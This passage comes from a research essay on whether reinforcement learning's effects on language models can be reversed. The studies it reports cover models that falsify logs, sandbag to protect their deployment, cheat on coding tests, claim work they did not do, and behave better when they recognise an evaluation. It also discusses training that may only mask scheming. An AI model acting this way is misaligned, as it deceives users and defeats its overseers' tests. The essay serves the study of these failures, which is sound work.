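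Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the hardest grade school problems it had solved, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. The reinforced models' responses were also highly probable under the starting model, but the researchers checked only two problems and averaged the probabilities over tokens. Such an average can stay high even when the rate of a behavior changes a lot.

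A smaller study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026), looked at 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The starting model solved each one within 64 attempts. Raising a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 64 to 100% takes at least 4.2 nats of change.

These results are good evidence that short reinforcement learning runs select among solutions the model already produces, but weaker evidence that the model changes little. Yue and colleagues found that the reinforced model never solved more of the problems than the starting model did, including some that the starting model had occasionally solved. In one run, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. A KL penalty with the coefficient DeepSeek used for R1-Zero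 didn't prevent this narrowing, and the share solved within 128 attempts was much lower with the penalty than without it.

Pass@k also doesn't measure how often a behavior occurs, which is what matters for cheating or fabrication. A user usually sees one response, so a reinforced model that cheats half the time is a problem even if its base model also cheated once in 128 attempts.

Other researchers dispute the claim that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model. Sullivan and Koller cite *ProRL*, in which Liu and colleagues (2025) found that longer training on unfamiliar reasoning tasks can produce new behavior. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that follows a curriculum. The September 2026 study of the 29 problems also concludes that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning. According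 to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the emerging consensus is that the effect depends on the starting point. Reinforcement learning sharpens selection where the base model already succeeds, and it may unlock new behavior near the limit of the model's ability.

Differences in sample size may explain some of the disagreement. A method that a base model uses once in 100,000 traces has about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,024 samples, so Yue and colleagues would probably miss it. In a run as long as R1-Zero's, the method would appear about 50 times even if its rate never rose, so training would have examples to reinforce.

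### How long these runs were

Most of this evidence comes from small models and short runs. The table compares R1-Zero's training run with others that researchers have described in enough detail.

| Run | Model size | Amount of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Koller | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | One or two passes through the training problems, at most 256 tokens per response |
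| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 billion | One pass through each dataset, 512 responses per step |
| Yue and colleagues' own runs | 7 billion | 2,000 training problems, 1,024 responses per step |
| OLMo 2 run in Lambert's lecture | 7 billion | About 1 million responses |
| R1-Zero | Far larger than the others | 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million responses |

The gap between these experiments and current frontier training is probably wider than the table suggests, because R1-Zero dates from January 2025 and developers of the leading closed models rarely publish comparable figures. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the link between KL divergence and forgetting is unknown at frontier scale. They tested larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, only with supervised fine-tuning, and those models also forgot, as the small one did.

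The OLMo 2 run is the most useful of these for judging longer training. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with no KL penalty. Divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing, a curve Lambert calls healthy. This was a single run, about a fifth as long as R1-Zero's, but it suggests that a model can keep improving without moving steadily farther from its base.

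Current training does less to keep models close to their base. According to Lambert, the developers of two leading open-weight families, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, use no KL penalty against a reference model. His own team dropped it for a command-line agent because a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The instabilities grew once a task took more than 10 turns and were absent in tasks of fewer than five. The language-model experiments in *RL's Razor* and Yue and colleagues' study used mostly short, self-contained problems, so they provide little evidence about the long agentic tasks on which the coding models learned to cheat.

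## How far later training reversed the changes

Without a KL penalty, nothing automatically pulls a model back toward its base during training, so developers have to correct unwanted behavior in other ways. They can start reinforcement learning from readable examples, add a reward for readable text, or do safety training afterward. They can also discard the changed model, as Anthropic did when it rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview.

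The best evidence that a change is reversible comes from training the same model further. A better-behaved successor is weaker evidence, because its developer may have used a training method that never produced the problem.

### How DeepSeek got readable reasoning

R1-Zero's traces mixed languages and were hard to read, and DeepSeek never repaired the model. To build its successor, R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on cleaned-up R1-Zero traces, so R1 inherited some of R1-Zero's text but none of its parameters.

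According to *DeepSeek-R1*, annotators cleaned some of the traces by rewriting them in a conversational style, a language model imitated their rewrites on the rest, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mainly for commercial reasons, since users like reasoning that sounds like a person thinking aloud. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, because it reflects the company's design choices and not humanlike thought.

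To discourage language mixing during reinforcement learning, DeepSeek then added the language-consistency score directly to the rest of the reward. A correct 1,000-word trace with 50 foreign words gets 0.05 less reward than one with none. By Korbak and colleagues' formula, at DeepSeek's β of 0.001, the difference multiplies the odds of the consistent trace over the mixed one by e⁵⁰, though this is only a rough estimate because DeepSeek rescales rewards. Mixing this much would increase the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points.

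The reward doesn't measure other kinds of drift. For example, a trace that uses "watchers" to mean graders receives the full reward, because "watchers" is an English word.

In DeepSeek's runs, starting from readable examples did not keep a model's language consistent unless training kept rewarding consistency. The seven-billion-parameter model had learned from the same starting examples as R1, but its language still became less consistent as reinforcement learning continued. DeepSeek also saw frequent language mixing during R1's second reinforcement learning stage, particularly when the prompts involved several languages.

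In that small experiment, consistency came with slightly lower coding scores but no clear loss in math. DeepSeek's large models allow a broader but less controlled comparison. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench programming problems solved by R1-Zero, three intermediate versions of R1, and R1 itself.

| Difficulty | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.1 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
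| Medium | 58.8 | 73.3 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Hard | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |

R1 also scored slightly higher on the AIME math competition (79.8% against 77.9%) but lower on GPQA's science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). Its extra training stages added new data as well as readability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. In math and coding, the rest of R1's training more than made up for any loss from readability. This doesn't refute Sullivan and Koller's conclusion that readable reasoning must reduce performance, because that conclusion concerns models at the limit of what is achievable.

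Alibaba's Qwen team built a similar safeguard into Qwen3. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of later training for the flagship models, two for reasoning and two to add a mode that answers without it. The team generated example traces with QwQ, a model that Jose had rated as often illegible (though poor serving may have affected his results). It then removed traces that reached wrong answers, repeated themselves, guessed, contradicted their own summaries, or mixed languages inappropriately. The team kept supervised training on these traces short to leave reinforcement learning more room to improve the model.

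The reasoning stage that followed used only 3,995 problems and lasted 170 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, though Qwen3's steps were large. Its readable traces could therefore reflect either a good starting point or a run too short to degrade it.

### Plainer and stranger traces from OpenAI

Safety training seems to have made the traces of OpenAI's o3 worse by adding most of the repetitive loops. The traces of the later GPT-5.1 were plainer, and nostalgebraist found them closer to ordinary human writing and to Claude's.

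In Apollo Research's counts, non-Latin text similarly declined and then returned. GPT-5 and an early GPT-5.2 model wrote less than one non-Latin token per 5,000 tokens, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote about 27 (0.55%). These tokens were more frequent where the reasoning had degraded into loops, so the count probably includes both a mostly harmless habit and a sign of breakdown.

OpenAI hasn't explained what made GPT-5.1's traces plainer. If it corrected them deliberately, a new oddity still appeared a few versions later. If GPT-5.1 started from different examples, its plainness is weak evidence of whether training can repair a model like o3.

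### Cheating and fabrication from one version to the next

Cheating rates for different models are hard to compare when they come from different tests, because the rate depends so much on the test. METR detected cheating in about 1% of o3's task attempts, Thaman in 11.8% of its runs, and Zhong and colleagues in 49% of its attempts at the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. If a developer had tested o3 on those SWE-bench tasks and its successor on METR's tasks, the cheating rate would have appeared to fall almost fiftyfold even if the model's behavior had not changed.

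Comparisons on the same test are more reliable, and for Anthropic's models they suggest a real improvement. In Thaman's benchmark, the exploit rate on standard jobs fell from 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to zero for the Claude 4.5 models. These results cover only shortcuts that Thaman's software could detect, and they don't include Anthropic's later models, which broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

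OpenAI's record is more mixed. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to acknowledge its limits or ask for clarification when a task is impossibly large or underspecified. It reports meaningfully less deception than in earlier models but calls these mitigations imperfect. On ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated slightly more often than o3 on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks (54% versus 49%) but far less often under the strictest LiveCodeBench prompt (1% versus 33%).

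GPT-5's later training thus seems to have made it better at obeying a ban on cheating, but not much less inclined to cheat when the ban was weaker. This helps developers who write strict prompts, but not users who don't know they need one. The improvement also may not have lasted. In June 2026, METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's tasks are longer than ImpossibleBench's, so we can't tell from the two results how much the rate rose.

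For fabrication, the most useful comparison uses a set of conversations that OpenAI wrote to test good behavior under pressure. In one, a user planning a health article asks whether a study the model had supposedly cited is real, and a good answer retracts the claim. The test covers seven traits, including truthfulness. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that scores rose substantially from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. Models still did relatively poorly on corrigibility (openness to correction) and on explaining their own thinking.

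All three models were tested on the same conversations, so a change of test can't explain the trend. But each model differs from the last in its pretraining, size and data, and the test measures a judge's rating of the model's behavior, not how often the model invents facts. The gains therefore don't show whether training removed a tendency to guess like o3's from GPT-5, whether GPT-5 had learned more facts, or whether it never developed that tendency as strongly.

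### What safety training did to o3

Comparing the late checkpoint with the released o3 gives a closer look at reversal, because safety training came between them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report rates for both models in three of their five test environments.

| Environment | Measure | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Log Falsification | Misaligned action | 95.2% | 0.7% |
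| Sandbagging questions | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Sandbagging questions | Misaligned action | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible Coding Task | Metagaming | 62.1% | 58.3% |

The later training removed nearly all of the falsification but made deliberate underperformance about six times as common. An average over the environments would have hidden this difference. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the released model underperformed at least partly because of what a high score would mean for its deployment or abilities. It kept underperforming when the researchers varied the scenario in many ways.

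They also explain why safety training might leave metagaming intact. A safety exercise has a grader too, so a model that reasons about what the grader wants can pass it without learning to care about the user or the rules. If the model guesses wrong, it may be easier for it to adjust its guess than to stop guessing. On this account, safety training teaches the model that graders prefer honesty, so it becomes honest when it expects such a grader.

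The five environments are artificial, and safety training may not have been the only change between the two models. Still, this is the closest comparison in the o3 research to the same model before and after correction, and it shows that training can cut a behavior from almost 100% of the time to under 1%.

### Anti-scheming training

OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to further reduce covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that they started with the public versions of o3 and o4-mini, which had already had alignment training. Any reduction was therefore in addition to what standard safety training had achieved.

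Researchers trained the model with deliberative alignment, using principles that forbade covert actions and strategic deception, required the model to report violations, and disallowed excuses such as serving a greater good.

After this training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though serious failures still occurred in rare cases. These rates come from 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built independently for different purposes. The tests differed from the training tasks, so the models can't simply have memorized what to do in each one.

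The improvement was much smaller on OpenAI's Chat Deception evaluation, which uses conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. In these, a model may, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it hasn't. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, still about one conversation in seven. OpenAI measures the two kinds of behavior differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may come from the model recognizing more often that it was being tested. Anti-scheming training made the model more aware of being evaluated, as ordinary capability training had done. The researchers also edited o3's reasoning traces and let the model continue. It took more covert actions when they removed its remarks about being evaluated and fewer when they inserted such remarks.

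Suppose training changed only how often o3 recognized a test, and o3 never misbehaved when it did. To lower the rate of misbehavior from 13% to 0.4%, o3 would have to recognize about 97% of the tests it had previously mistaken for real situations. That change is so large that test awareness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless o3 often recognizes tests without writing so. The calculation can't rule that out, because the reasoning traces wouldn't show it.

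Apollo Research argues that removing scheming looks the same from outside as teaching a model to hide it better, because the bad behavior disappears either way. It suggests that a training method should work in situations far from its training examples, keep working when the model can tell whether it is being tested, and work on a model that already has misaligned goals. The anti-scheming results partly meet the first requirement but, as the edited traces showed, not the second.

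### A small share of different training

In the beneficial-trait study, Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning could spread good behavior as widely as other experiments had spread bad behavior. They wrote synthetic conversations around 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 domains, each with specific criteria for a good answer. In one example, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots made brighter within 50 minutes. The model should avoid updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain and prepare a way to undo any change it makes.

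They replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on the ordinary mixture alone with the same amount of computing. To see whether the effects spread across domains, they also trained a version in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations and tested it in other domains.

| Content of the 5% | Evaluations | Better than baseline | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
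|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | 53 alignment and benefit tests | 44 | 30 | 3 |
| Health only | 19 alignment tests outside health | 17 | 14 | 1 |

The first model gained 9.1 percentage points on average. The health-only version improved by 26.4 points on a test of whether models cheat on impossible coding tasks, from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best. The training therefore reduced cheating but came nowhere near eliminating it. The health-only version's gain on a test for the broad malice seen in emergent misalignment was smaller and not statistically significant.

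The improvements depended on what training rewarded in the conversations, which made up one-twentieth of the data. Rewarding the traits significantly improved seven of the ten tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues checked, while rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following in the same conversations significantly improved none.

Both models went through reinforcement learning in parallel from the same starting point, so these results don't strictly measure reversal. They show that changing a small part of the reward can produce a different model by the end of the run. The experiment also included no deliberately faulty tasks, so it can't show whether a 5% share of good conversations would offset a set of environments like the one that produced Hacker-Opus.

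Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how well the improvement withstood harmful prompts and fine-tuning. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on health tests fell by 0.25 and the new model's by 0.12. They then fine-tuned a beneficial-trait model on harmful medical answers. Its score on the general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without reinforcement learning. The researchers point out that the second comparison doesn't separate the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning in general. Heavy reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's existing behavior, good or bad, harder to change.

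### Undone or masked

A behavior is undone if the model no longer tends toward it, even in situations very unlike its corrective training. It is masked if the model still tends toward it but doesn't show it when its input suggests it is being monitored, or no longer mentions it. Both produce the same scores on ordinary tests, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

The released o3's low rate of metagaming in Log Falsification could have two explanations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. They say they are working on a way to tell these apart. They also warn that training directly against metagaming could teach a model to avoid detection.

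The evidence suggests that later training did not completely remove metagaming. Its rate stayed close to the earlier level in the Impossible Coding Task and more than doubled on the sandbagging questions. Metagaming also occurred occasionally in real use, although the models did not mention their deployment setting in any of the confirmed examples. The low rates in real use include only metagaming that the models wrote out and a reviewer confirmed.

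The strongest sign of masking is that the habit can return, as it seemed to when Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave safety-trained models further capability training. Similarly, the language of DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model drifted after a clean supervised start, and Khursheed and colleagues' models learned to cheat despite earlier training on rules that forbade it. In each case, a stage that rewarded only results weakened what an earlier stage had taught.

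Such a return doesn't prove that the earlier disposition was still there, since the same pressure could have created it again. But the behavior was probably masked if it comes back much faster than it first appeared, and probably gone if it takes just as long. Researchers could test this by applying the same capability training to the released o3 and to an early checkpoint from the original run, then counting the steps each needs to reach a given rate of the behavior.

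A behavior can return more easily if later training leaves even a small amount of it. At a rate of 0.4%, it still appears about twice in a batch of 512 traces. If it earned more reward than the alternatives, the plain policy gradient rule, with the same constant of 0.1 as before, would take about 1,250 steps to bring it back to 13%. Starting from one in 10,000, it would take about 50,000 steps. A developer who plans more capability training therefore has good reason to keep reducing the rate after it is too low to trouble users. The calculation assumes that the new training tasks reward the behavior, which is plausible for cheating on tests and less so for lying to a safety board.

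Some readers doubt that there was much to undo. A skeptical post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's own statements that successful reward hacking stayed very rare and that metagaming is not harmful in itself, then examines the transcripts they published. In one, the late o3 checkpoint is asked whether the question itself is part of how developers oversee the model. A model could hardly answer that without thinking about oversight, so the transcript is weak evidence of a general habit. The objection doesn't apply to the five environments, where the scenarios concerned logs, surveys, code and games, and the rate rose within a single run.

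### What reversal means for the small-update argument

The reversals partly support the view that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model does things it could already do. If so, further training should be able to change the rates back, and o3's falsified logs are a dramatic example. The change needed can also be small, since lowering o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4% could take as little as 0.12 nats per response. Defenders of this view can add that good behavior spread from health conversations to coding tests, as one would expect if training selects among characters that a model learned from human text.

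However, the same results make the base model a worse guide to the finished one. Even complete knowledge of o3's base model would not be enough to predict whether the trained model would falsify the logs 95% of the time or less than 1%, because that depended on the later training stages. In the beneficial-trait study, the two models shared a starting point and 95% of their training data, but differed in how often they cheated and deceived. Pretraining may make these behaviors possible, but the reward caused these differences.

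Critics of the small-update argument can't call language mixing an unavoidable result of outcome rewards if a simple word count can control it with little downside. Defenders of the argument also can't cite clean language in a released model as proof that outcome rewards barely affect language, because the developer may have rewarded clean language throughout training.

Corrective training worked best on problems that developers could measure directly. A program can count the foreign words in a trace, and the model can raise its score only by writing fewer of them. Developers measure covert behavior with tests, but capability training and anti-scheming training both made the models better at recognizing when they were being tested.
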